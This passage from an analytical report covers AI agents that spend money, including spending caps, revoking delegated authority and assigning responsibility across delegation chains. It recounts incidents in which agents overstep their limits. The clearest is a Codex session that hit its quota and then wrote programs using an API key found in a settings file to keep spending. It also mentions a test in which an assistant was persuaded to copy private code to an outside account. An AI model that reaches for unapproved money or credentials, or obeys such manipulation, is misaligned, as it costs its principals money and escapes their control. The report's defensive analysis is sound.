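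Tracing an action is easier when one company runs all the agents in the chain, because it can use its own logs and does not have to prove anything to outsiders. Even so, few companies seem able to do this. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents.

### Keeping the records private

A log that links every purchase to a person also reveals what that person is doing. If Dana's employer is planning to buy a competitor, her order for company records might give the plan away. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that full audit records can conflict with the European data protection rule that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need.

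HDP tokens, for example, are signed but not encrypted, so anyone who receives one can read it. An issuer can use an opaque code instead of Dana's name when it creates the token. But if an agent removes her details later, the first signature no longer matches, and the recipient can't verify the token.

One reply is selective disclosure, showing each party only what it needs. AP2, for example, shows the payment companies only a digest of the order. A digest alone might not hide a simple order, because someone could compute the digests of likely orders and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to use a type of signature that contains a random element.

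Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a proof of concept that uses them to show that a particular request complies with a policy. A seller could in principle learn that an order fits Dana's budget without learning what the budget is.

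*AI Identity* argues that even these proofs leave a trail. Each check reveals that an agent asked to be verified, when and by whom, and anyone who collects enough of these events can map an organisation's activity. Investigators also need to link events, and the survey found no framework that lets them do so while preserving privacy.

Some proposals keep the visitor anonymous. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes PACT, in which a website that knows a visitor well issues an anonymous token to her browser. Other sites can accept the token as evidence that a real person is present, but can't use it to track her. In July 2026, the IETF group behind Web Bot Auth scheduled 40 minutes for a draft on anonymous authentication, as much time as for its main protocol. Anonymous tokens may help a website limit abuse, but the data firm can't use them to identify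 the person responsible for a disputed order.

A pseudonym that someone can trace to a name in a dispute suits purchases better. Dana's wallet provider could identify her to the data firm by one code and to the computing company by another, and keep a list linking both codes to her name. The two sellers couldn't combine their records by comparing codes. If the data firm had a valid claim, it could ask the provider or a court to reveal Dana's name.

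This answers much of the objection, because a seller and an investigator don't need the same access. But the provider can still link all of Dana's purchases, and so could anyone who stole its list. Splitting the list between two organisations would reduce that risk, but an investigator would then need both to cooperate. The rules would also have to specify who may look up the name behind a pseudonym and how long the provider must keep the list, because a code that nobody can match to a name is no more useful to the data firm than a wallet address.

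## Limiting and stopping runaway spending

Good records help an auditor after the money is spent, but they don't stop an agent that keeps buying. In three cases from 2026, an agent spent far more than the person or firm behind it expected. All three agents used ordinary accounts with cloud and AI companies, and none bought from another agent or paid through x402. Each supplier therefore knew whom to bill, but no limit stopped the spending in time.

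### Three unexpected bills

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May, an agent using the name JertLinc3522 asked to join it. In a message quoted in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent wrote that its user, JertLinc, had asked it to connect to and index the network, and had given it an AWS key that would expire the following week.

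*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors, to scan a network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the cost arose because the agent ran the same template again whenever the setup failed, which added more servers. The bill reached $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, before the operator shut the agent down. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked DN42's members for donations.

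Cross found no spending ceiling. The key's expiry date limited only how long the agent could use it, and a full week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700. The agent kept running while members of DN42 tried to confuse it. Cross describes this as resisting shutdown, but those members had no authority over the agent and couldn't cancel its servers. Cross also misidentifies the operator as the blogger Lan Tian, whose own post attributes the agent to JertLinc.

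*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes a much faster case, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company had deployed an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had let it read and change its billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent tried to correct the record over and over. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

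Churchill mentions no refund, so the company presumably paid. He argues that the agent needed a ceiling that the system checked before each paid call. He also argues that adversarial testing would not have caught the fault, because nobody attacked the agent. An ordinary test with a corrupted record might have caught it, though.

The third bill was smaller, but the person billed documented it in more detail. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 (2026) describes dividing a batch of image and video analysis among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each session was told to keep working until its part was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription with a usage quota. When one used up the quota, it wrote programs that called OpenAI's API, which OpenAI bills separately. The programs took the API key from an application's settings file in the same folder and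 could also use Google's Gemini.

In one day, the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI that cost about $453, plus an unknown amount at Google. dev112 had forbidden the ChatGPT website but had not thought to forbid the API, because another coding agent, Claude Code, had always asked before spending money. Both companies refused a refund, so dev112 paid. The subscription quota stopped the spending it covered, but the API key had no limit and nothing kept it out of the agent's reach.

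### The greatest possible loss

Suppose an agent starts making bad purchases. The most its principal can lose is

L = min(H, U + r × (n + s))

Here U is the value of unexpired payments that the agent has already signed, and r is the rate at which it commits new money. The time it takes somebody to notice is n, and the time that person then takes to stop the agent is s. H is the amount left under a hard cap. Without a hard cap, only the second part of the formula applies. The actual loss may be smaller because some purchases may be useful.

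Suppose Dana's data agent malfunctions and buys the same record once a second, which costs $1.20 a minute. Dana checks on it once an hour and needs five minutes to stop it, so it could run for 65 minutes and spend $78. Payments from the previous five minutes could add another $6 if they haven't settled. But the agent's wallet holds only $30, so she can't lose more than that. With a $500 wallet, she could lose the full $84.

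The accounting agent spent about $3.33 a call and more than $800 a minute. If somebody had noticed after five minutes and taken another five to stop it, the company would have lost over $8,000. A $100 cap would have stopped it after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds. But the system would have had to count each call before sending it. If it had counted only finished calls, and 50 were in progress when the total reached $100, those calls would have added another $167 to the bill.

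A slow loss can become just as large if nobody notices it. In LLMjacking attacks, thieves use stolen access to run AI models at someone else's expense. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) cites Google's figure of more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. At $100,000 a day, thieves spend about $69 a minute, a twelfth of the accounting agent's rate, and would reach $1 million in ten days.

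H has to include every source of money that the agent can reach, because a single source without a limit leaves the total unlimited. Dana's $30 wallet limits her loss to $30 only if the data agent can't also find her card number or an API key. dev112's agent could reach a subscription and API keys from two companies, and the subscription's quota didn't limit spending through the keys.

### Limits that the agent can't change

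A limit in the agent's instructions is easy to add. dev112 now tells every agent not to use paid APIs and to save its state and stop when it reaches a quota. That sentence might have prevented the $453 bill, but the agent still had the means to spend the money. A reliable limit has to sit where the agent has no permission to edit it:

| Limit | What it restricts | Where to put it | How money can still escape |
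|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Total spending | With the wallet provider or card issuer, in a smart contract, or in a gateway that holds the keys and makes the payments | An automatic top-up, or another key |
| Rate limit | Spending per minute | With the supplier or in the gateway, with one count for all the agents | A slow loss continues until somebody notices |
| Alert | Time until somebody notices | In a billing or monitoring system that the agent can't edit | The alert arrives late, or nobody reads it |
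| Allowed-seller list | Who can receive money | In the wallet, with the card issuer or in the gateway | The agent overspends with an allowed seller |
| Expiry time | How long the authority lasts | In the signed grant, with the seller, wallet or contract checking its own clock | The agent spends quickly, or leaves a rented server running |

If an agent's credential lets it spend money and change its spending limit, the agent can remove that limit. With an AWS key that has full administrator rights, for example, an agent can rent servers and delete the account's budget alerts. The principal should therefore set limits with a separate login that the agent can't access.

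A rate limit gives people time to react. At ten calls a minute, the accounting agent would have spent $2,000 in an hour instead of $50,000. But if nobody had looked for 48 hours, it would have spent $96,000. Limits in dollars per minute are often better than limits in calls per minute, because the price per call varies widely. Ten calls would have cost the financial company $33 a minute, while Dana's agent would spend 20 cents a minute and need 100 minutes to fetch its records.

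An alert on a monthly total can also come late. dev112 had set one at $480, 80% of a $600 monthly limit. July's other spending came to only about $359, so the alert couldn't have gone off until the agent had spent at least $120 or so. An alert for unusual hourly spending could have gone off sooner. It couldn't have relied on the agent's own log, because the programs Codex had written made the API calls as separate processes, and Codex recorded nothing about them. dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard.

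A seller list offers little protection against an agent that buys too much from a familiar supplier. All three agents bought from companies their principals already used. dev112 couldn't have blocked OpenAI by name without also blocking the subscription, so the list would have had to distinguish between the two services. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Mandiant test that shows the same weakness. Testers persuaded a company's AI assistant to copy private code to an outside account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub, and nothing checked whose account received the code.

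### Why a cloud bill is a poor spending cap

A cloud account usually works on credit. The supplier delivers the service first, then collects usage records from many machines, applies discounts and free allowances, and adds the cost to the customer's account. This often takes hours, so an alert or automatic shutdown based on the account's total triggers late. If the total is h hours old, an agent that spends r dollars an hour can exceed the limit by r × h dollars before the alert or shutdown triggers. With an eight-hour delay, the DN42 agent could have spent nearly $2,200 before the first charge appeared, and the accounting agent would have spent its $50,000 within the first hour.

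The supplier also can't know the final price of a rented server in advance, because it depends on when somebody switches the server off. Switching it off automatically could interrupt a live website or destroy unsaved work, so a budget setting in a cloud account may only send a message. Jamison (2026), in *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, calls surprise AWS bills one of the most common problems for startups and offers an agent that scans accounts for missing budget alerts. Adding these alerts would help people notice overspending sooner, but wouldn't stop a purchase.

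dev112's July bill came to $812.47 despite the $600 limit. dev112 couldn't tell whether the limit had reacted too late or was never meant to stop spending. The account also recharged itself from a card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. Prepaid credit works as a hard cap only if nothing refills it automatically.

A principal can send every paid call through a gateway that keeps its own count of spending, rather than depend on the bill. Before each call, the gateway sets aside the highest possible price, then corrects the total once the actual price is known. For a server, it can set aside the cost of the whole rental and shut the server down when the rental ends. Dana's compute agent would need $12.50 available before its five hours began. The gateway must be the only holder of the API key, or the agent can call the supplier directly.

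### Cancelling authority throughout a chain

Suppose Dana discovers that her data agent is buying bad records. It has also hired the cleaning agent and given it $4, and the compute agent is renting a server. If Dana stops only the main agent, the other three may continue. She should cancel things in this order:

1. **Money.** She moves the remaining funds out of the agents' wallets, freezes the virtual card and switches off automatic top-ups. This limits the loss even if she overlooks something later.
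2. **The main agent's authority.** She cancels its grant, including its right to create or renew grants for others. If she started with the sub-agents, the main agent could replace each grant as she cancelled it.
3. **The sub-agents' authority.** She cancels the grants of the data, compute and cleaning agents and replaces any API keys they could read.
4. **Signed payments.** She closes payment channels and either cancels unused payments or waits for them to expire.
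5. **Continuing charges.** She saves any work on the rented server, shuts it down, and stops the agents' programs along with any programs they started.

Software should do as much of this as possible at once. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, recommends automated procedures that revoke credentials, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. At the accounting agent's rate, a person who took two minutes to complete the first step would lose more than $1,600.

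A signed x402 payment can remain valid after Dana's authority ends because the token's contract checks only the payment, not the grants behind it. USDC's contract lets a payer cancel a payment's unused one-time number, but somebody may submit the payment before the cancellation takes effect. Emptying the wallet before anyone collects also makes the payment fail. If Dana refills the wallet before the payment expires, the holder can still collect, so she should wait until all the signed payments have expired.

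A sub-agent's token can keep working for a similar reason. A seller that checks a capability token without contacting the issuer may accept the cleaning agent's token long after Dana has cancelled the main agent's, unless the seller consults a current list of cancelled grants. OAuth has the same problem if the server issued the sub-agent a separate token, because cancelling the parent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the sub-agent's. A smart contract that checks every delegation at the moment of payment avoids this problem. If Dana disables the first delegation, payments by all the agents below it fail.

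Short expiry times on tokens reduce the damage when a cancellation doesn't reach every seller. Google Cloud recommends that agents reviewing code use short-lived tokens that work only for the code under review. Dana could give the cleaning agent a token that lasts five minutes and covers only address checks, and renew it while the work continues. Once she stopped renewing it, the agent could spend for at most another five minutes, and never more than its $4. A sub-agent's token should never expire later than its parent's. Otherwise, an agent whose authority ends at 6 p.m. could issue a one-hour token at 5:50 that works until 6:50.

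Dana can cancel only the grants and keys she knows about. Kroll's *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System* warns of "ghost agents", which nobody owns or uses any more but whose credentials still work. Dana could use the grant entries in her log to find every grant that came from the main agent's grant.

Shared keys make runaway spending harder to stop, because replacing one interrupts everything that uses it. dev112 had to replace keys that an application also needed. Because the agent and the application shared a Gemini key, their charges could not be separated. A separate key for each agent would avoid both problems.

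### When the cap is too low

A tight cap can also waste money. Suppose Dana limits the compute agent to $10, enough for four of the five hours it needs. If the program saves its results only at the end, she pays $10 and gets nothing. Saving every hour would avoid most of that loss, because she could raise the cap and let the program finish from its last save.

A fault in Codex showed how a cap can stop ordinary work. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that in late June 2026, users found that a single message could use up their entire quota. Codex had been running too many automatic code reviews, creating extra subtasks and retrying failed work in the background. It also counted some requests that never finished against the quota. The quota limited how much the fault could consume, but it also stopped people who had done nothing unusual. OpenAI reset everyone's quota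 twice within 48 hours.

Legitimate spending can also be as high as a runaway agent's. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents consume more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). The DN42 agent spent less than that, so the amount alone wouldn't have revealed a fault. Use at OpenAI is also growing quickly, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If spending doubles every month, a cap at four times today's level will start to block ordinary work after two months. Few companies use agents as heavily as OpenAI does, but any fixed cap needs regular review if use is growing.

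Whether to raise a cap depends on how likely the agent is to need the extra money and how likely it is to waste it. Suppose Dana is choosing between a $20 cap and a $30 cap for the data agent. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the job will need more than $20, and that stopping early would cost her $100 in delay and wasted work. The lower cap has an expected cost of $5. If there is a 1% chance that the agent will malfunction and waste the extra $10, the higher cap has an expected cost of 10 cents.

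At the same 1% chance of runaway spending, raising the accounting agent's cap from $100 to $50,000 would add an expected $499 to the cost of each run. If the agent's normal work took 60 calls, or about $200, a cap of $300 would cover that work and some retries. The system could warn the agent at $250 so that it had enough money left to save its work before asking a person for more.

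## Tracing a bad purchase back through the chain

A spending cap limits how much an agent can buy, but Dana can stay within every limit and still buy something she shouldn't. Suppose she publishes her report, and three weeks later the owner of a commercial company directory demands $5,000. The report mentions a company that the owner invented and planted in the directory to catch people who copy it. The fake company is record 417 of the 1,000 that Dana's data agent bought, and the data firm had no licence to sell any of them.

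Dana had thought of this and, in her request, told the main agent to buy only from sellers that could show a licence for their data.

### From the receipt back to Dana

Suppose for now that every record has survived. An investigator can then start from the receipt for record 417 and ask the same four questions at each step.

| Step and what the record contains | Who authorised? | Who chose? | Who could have known? | Who could have stopped it? |
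|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Receipt:** $0.02 to the data firm's wallet for record 417 | Whoever held the paying key | Unknown so far | The data firm | The data firm, by not selling |
| **Key:** the wallet provider's log links it to the data agent | The data agent signed | Unknown so far | Not the provider, which saw only an address and an amount | The provider, if Dana had given it a list of allowed sellers |
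| **Data agent:** it compared three listings and took the cheapest, which said "fully licensed" but offered no proof | The main agent, through grant G2 | The data agent | The data agent, by asking for the licence | The data agent, by buying elsewhere |
| **Grant G2:** up to $30, any seller of company data | The main agent | The main agent set the terms | Anyone who compared G2 with Dana's request | Software that rejects a grant with a missing condition |
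| **Main agent:** its log holds Dana's full request | Dana, through grant G1 | The main agent left out the licence condition | The main agent, which had the request | The main agent, by copying the condition into G2 |
| **Dana:** she approved G1 and the $50 | Dana | Dana chose the agent and the budget | Dana, but only by reading G2 or checking the seller | Dana, by asking to approve each new seller |

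Every signature was valid and the data agent stayed within its budget. On Dana's side, the purchase went wrong when the main agent passed on the task without the licence condition. If the condition had been part of the signed grant G1, attenuation would have prevented this, provided it applied to conditions as well as money. But Dana had typed the condition into her request, which no automatic check covered.

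"The main agent could have known" means only that the software had the information. Software can't answer for the omission, so the investigator has to ask whether the company that supplies the main agent could have known that the agent sometimes drops conditions. The company has to explain the omission if it had tested handovers or received similar complaints, and Dana has to explain it if she wrote the software that creates the grants.

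### The seller's own chain

A separate trace follows the receipt into the data firm, whose records link the receiving wallet to the firm's selling agent. The log shows that this agent copied entry 417 from the directory's website and paid $0.012 for a model call to convert the entry to the firm's format. An employee had authorised the agent to use "any public website".

The selling agent chose the directory, but the employee wrote the instruction that allowed that choice. She could have known that directories often forbid resale, and this one published its terms. She could have limited the agent to sources the firm had licensed, and her managers could have required a check of every new source. The model company processed the text but could not tell whether the firm held a licence.

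The firm is more responsible than anyone on Dana's side, because it sold goods it had no right to sell and falsely described them as licensed. The main agent's omission explains why Dana failed to avoid a bad seller, but it doesn't make her responsible for the firm's copying, since neither she nor her agents gave the selling agent any authority.

Dana can't carry out this second trace without the firm's cooperation or a court order.

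### When one record is missing

If grant G2 has disappeared, the investigator can still see that Dana asked for licensed data and that the data agent bought some without proof of a licence. But the investigator cannot tell whether the main agent dropped the condition or the data agent received it and ignored it. If different companies supply the two agents, each company can blame the other.

Other gaps change the answer in different ways:

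| Missing record | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Dana's original request | Whether the main agent dropped the licence condition or Dana never set one |
| The wallet provider's log, if the sub-agents share a wallet | Whether the data agent or the compute agent paid |
| A saved copy of the listing | Whether the firm claimed to have a licence |
| The selling agent's source log | Whether the firm copied the directory or bought the entries from somebody who had |

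The first gap is the most unfair to Dana, because the remaining records make the main agent's mistake look like hers. A missing request isn't evidence that she set no condition.

Even complete logs may not explain a choice. *Auditable Agents* points out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The data agent's log shows that it opened the listing and then bought the records, but not whether the words "fully licensed" affected its decision. The investigator could get some evidence by rerunning the comparison without those words, although a language model may choose differently each time.

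### Many small failures

In another version of the case, the selling agent took the entries from a website that falsely offered them under an open licence. The employee had approved the site after a reasonable check, and nobody can identify who ran it. The trace is as complete as anyone could make it, but the person most at fault can't be held to account.

That leaves three small failures, none of which looks like a $5,000 mistake. Dana didn't read G2. The main agent's supplier hadn't tested whether conditions survive a handover. The data agent's supplier let that agent accept a seller's word.

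Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the common responses of assigning responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and proposed judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently.

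Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rules out the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The data agent's supplier might say that any shopping agent would have picked the cheapest listing, but every other supplier could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse when a person should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely, even if she couldn't foresee the particular one. The main agent's supplier didn't need to foresee record 417 to be responsible, because it should have known that a language model sometimes leaves out a condition when it rewrites an instruction.

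Thompson acknowledges a limit to this approach. Even after an investigator has found every individual fault, the harm may exceed all of them combined. He proposes giving named people the duty of watching for defects in an organisation's structure and correcting them. In Dana's case, her employer could put someone in charge of how its agents pass on conditions. If the same failure happened again, that person would have to explain why she hadn't fixed the defect.

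She would need enough independence to criticise the system and enough inside knowledge to understand it, and Thompson warns that the two can conflict. An employee of the main agent's supplier would know the software best but might be reluctant to report its faults. The proposal also deals only with the future, so it doesn't settle who should answer for the first $5,000.

An inquiry can also give a full account of what happened without naming anyone responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 published a 567-page report and deliberately assigned no individual blame. According to Thompson, one of its chairs later said that a list of names would have blown the commission apart. That choice was political, and a company investigating its own agents could have similar reasons not to blame individuals.

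### When nobody controlled the choice

The problem of many hands arises when several people each had some control. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be nobody with enough control to be responsible.

Matthias starts from the condition that a person is responsible for something only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so she accepts responsibility when she switches it on. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that changes its own rules during use undermines both assignments of responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave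 no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn.

Dana's data agent raises a similar difficulty even if it learns nothing during the task. She can't predict which listing it will pick, and the agent's supplier can't work it out from the code.

One reply is that the gap is smaller than it looks. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems doesn't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers. The same reasoning applies to Dana's agents. Nobody could have predicted the purchase of record 417, but any competent supplier could predict that an agent looking for cheap data will sometimes buy from a seller without a licence. A gap remains only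 for kinds of error that nobody could reasonably have expected.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several kinds. The division is useful here because a supplier that may not deserve blame for an unexpected error can still explain what happened and correct the software. Finding that no one is to blame also leaves open who pays for the error. Matthias notes that society already uses insurance and taxes to spread the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault.

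### Blaming the nearest person

An investigation can also settle on a person too quickly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may blame someone who had little control over an automated system. That person is a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, gives the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and the safety driver in an Uber car as examples.

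If the main agent had shown Dana a message reading "Buy 1,000 licensed company records for $20?" and she had approved it, the log would contain her signature on this exact purchase, and an investigator might stop there. But she would have seen the seller's claim that the records were licensed stated as fact, with no warning that it was unchecked. The employee at the data firm could be blamed in the same way if her managers give her dozens of agents to supervise and then point to her name on the grant.

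The idea doesn't excuse everyone involved in a failure. Thompson, who was writing about officials rather than operators of machines, argues that having few options doesn't remove a person's responsibility, but that any blame must take account of the options she really had. If the message had said "This seller has provided no proof of a licence", Dana could have refused, and she would bear real responsibility for approving the purchase.

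*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes designing such requests to avoid approval fatigue. Routine steps would go ahead without interruption, but when the system is uncertain, a person would have to give reasons or intervene. The paper calls this "cognitive friction". A question about an unproven licence would be worth interrupting Dana for.

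### An agent that guarantees the rest of the chain

The same framework includes a rule for long delegation chains, where nobody can expect the user to audit an agent several hops away. Tomašev and colleagues call the rule a liability firebreak. At a set point in the chain, an agent has two options:

1. It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down, and can't pass that liability on.
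2. It stops and asks the human principal for new authority.

Suppose the main agent reaches a firebreak before it issues G2. Under the first option, it promises that Dana won't bear any loss caused by the data agent or by anyone the data agent hires. Dana then has one place to take her complaint, without having to work out which agent made the mistake. Under the second option, the main agent tells her that it is about to let another agent buy from any seller, and asks whether she agrees. She might then notice that the licence condition is missing.

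Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. It is better to put one before Dana publishes the report than before she buys the records, since she could discard bad data before anyone else saw it. With a check at that point, she would have lost $20 on useless records instead of facing a $5,000 demand.

The problem with the first option is that the main agent owns nothing. The $5 in its wallet belongs to Dana, so if it compensated her from that wallet, she would be paying herself. The framework also makes each agent liable to the one that hired it. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A claims against B for C's mistakes, and B then claims against C. Between companies, this resembles ordinary subcontracting. But if Dana's main agent claimed against her data agent, she would be on both sides of the dispute.

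The promise is therefore worth only as much as the firm or fund behind it:

- **The agent's supplier** could give the guarantee in its own name. If one task in 10,000 led to a $5,000 claim, the guarantee would cost it an average of 50 cents a task.
- **An insurer** could cover the loss for a premium, but it would want to know which agents were likely to join the chain.
- **A deposit** could secure the promise. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's side put money in escrow before the work starts and lose it if a challenge succeeds.

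A deposit helps Dana only if someone else pays it and it is large enough. A $20 deposit would match the price of the records but cover only 0.4% of the directory owner's demand. A seller that had to deposit $5,000 to make a $20 sale would probably decline the order.

Timing is another weakness. In the proposed scheme, the buyer has to challenge the work within a fixed period and post a matching deposit. The directory's owner complained after three weeks, by which time the seller might already have its deposit back. An error found late would still lower the seller's reputation score, which might protect the next buyer but wouldn't compensate Dana.

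A firebreak should name the company that gives the guarantee, the maximum it will pay and the date cover ends. If no company signs, the agent should have only the second option.

### Dividing responsibility by formula

Instead of making one party answer for the whole chain, Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, divides responsibility among its members. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority that the next agent receives. For a chain of k agents, the accountability weight of agent j is

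wⱼ = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ) × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. Each agent thus answers for the authority that reached it and that it didn't pass on.

Suppose the data agent had hired a search agent to help it pick the seller, and the three handovers had degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

| Party | Authority received | Authority passed on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
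| Dana | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10, which the formula omits |
| Main agent | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Data agent | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Search agent | 0.36 | None | 0.36 |

Sun states that the agents' weights add up to one, but here they add up to 0.90. The proof has a small error, leaving 1 instead of the first degree α₁ after the terms cancel. The statement is true only if the originator delegates everything. Adding a weight of 1 − α₁ for the originator, here 0.10 for Dana, brings the total to one.

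The repair exposes a more serious problem. If Dana passes on all her authority, α₁ is 1 and her weight is zero. Any agent in the middle that passes on everything it received also has a weight of zero. If everybody does this, the last agent bears all the responsibility, however little it owns and however carelessly the others chose it. A person could therefore reduce her share by supervising less, even though she could have chosen to keep some control.

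The weights also don't depend on what anyone did. The search agent gets 0.36 whether it found a convincing forged licence or ignored a warning that the data was stolen. It is also unclear how to measure the degrees for a purchase. Sun describes partial delegation as blending an agent's action with a baseline, which makes sense for dividing an investment portfolio, but an agent that has to choose one of three sellers can't blend them.

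Sun also proves a ceiling on any single agent's weight, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)ᵏ, where ᾱ is the highest degree in the chain. With these numbers the ceiling is 0.999, far above the largest weight of 0.36, so it rules out almost nothing. The first version of the work reports no experiments, but Sun plans to check the ceiling on 10,000 random chains. This would test the inequality but not whether the weights are fair.

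The formula is a poor basis for dividing the $5,000, but it could still help an investigator decide where to look first, since it identifies the agents that kept the most control.

### A new agreement at every handover

A signed agreement can record what each agent committed to do, so nobody has to estimate its share of the decision. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes agreements that list the task, the conditions for accepting the work and the evidence the parties require. Whenever an agent passes on part of its task, it and the receiving agent sign a new agreement. Each agreement has its own digest, and an investigator can use the series of digests to follow the handovers and judge each one separately.

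Dana's agreement with the main agent requires licensed records, but the main agent's agreement with the data agent doesn't. So the data agent kept its agreement, and the main agent broke its agreement with Dana. The main agent would still be responsible if it had delegated everything, because its own agreement would still stand. RAILS would enter the failure in the main agent's performance record, which also covers its choice of sub-agents and the terms it gave them.

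The scheme also grades evidence. An agent's unsupported statement about its own work ranks lowest. A signed statement ranks only slightly higher, because the signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true. A receipt from an outside system with no stake in the outcome ranks above both. If Dana's agreement required a receipt from a licence registry, the words "fully licensed" would not meet that requirement. RAILS would not approve the purchase, and an escrow service could hold the $20.

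de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested this rule on 180 artificial cases with nine language models as judges. When the only evidence for defective work was the agent's own report, the models approved between none and 96.7% of it. Under the rule, none of it passed, which follows directly from excluding such reports. The rule has a cost, because an honest seller without outside proof would fail too.

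If the main agent had also drafted Dana's agreement and left out the licence condition, every later check would still pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that their guarantee doesn't cover an agreement that misstates what the user wanted, and that no protocol can protect someone who signs without reading. They also concede that checks can cost more than a small purchase is worth, so Dana would need one agreement for the $20 order rather than 1,000 for the individual records.

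Software still produces the signatures. An agent with a bad performance record may lose future work, unless its supplier registers it again under a new name. RAILS decides who was at fault and what should happen to money that others hold, but it has no funds of its own. It could instruct an escrow service to return Dana's $20. To recover the $5,000, she would need a firm that had agreed to pay or that the law could compel to pay.

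## Who bears the loss in law

Dana has paid $20 for records that the data firm had no right to sell, and the directory's owner wants $5,000 from her. She could try to recover money from the data firm, a bank or card issuer that handled a payment, or the company that supplied her agents. A different body of law governs each claim, and lawmakers wrote nearly all of these laws with human buyers in mind. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, found no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK that specifically addresses purchases by AI agents.

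### When two programs make a contract

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute for American states, two electronic agents can form a contract without a person involved at the moment of sale. The Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*) applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act leads to much the same result if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

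When the data agent orders 1,000 records and the selling agent accepts, Dana and the data firm have a contract. Under UETA, the intent a contract requires comes from people's decision to program and use the machines.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a program's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the order of records, the answer to all three questions is Dana, even if another company hosts her agent.

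Attribution only establishes whose order it was. Other law decides whether Dana has to pay for it, for instance if the seller lied.

Article 8, an optional provision, protects the user of a program from being bound by some of the program's unexpected actions. Suppose a fault makes the selling agent offer records at $0.002 each instead of $0.02, and the data agent buys 1,000 for $2. The data firm still has to pay $12 for model calls, so it loses $10. Under article 8, Dana couldn't hold the firm to the sale if the firm couldn't reasonably have expected the price and Dana knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

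But Dana never saw the price, and her software has no knowledge in the legal sense. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a program's user "knows", perhaps from the program's design and deployment, but left the question to judges. UETA doesn't settle it either. It lets individuals undo some of their own errors when dealing with a machine, but leaves a machine's errors mainly to the parties' agreement and the ordinary law of mistake.

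Businesses can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to handle such errors. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this kind of trade in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### Agency law without a legal agent

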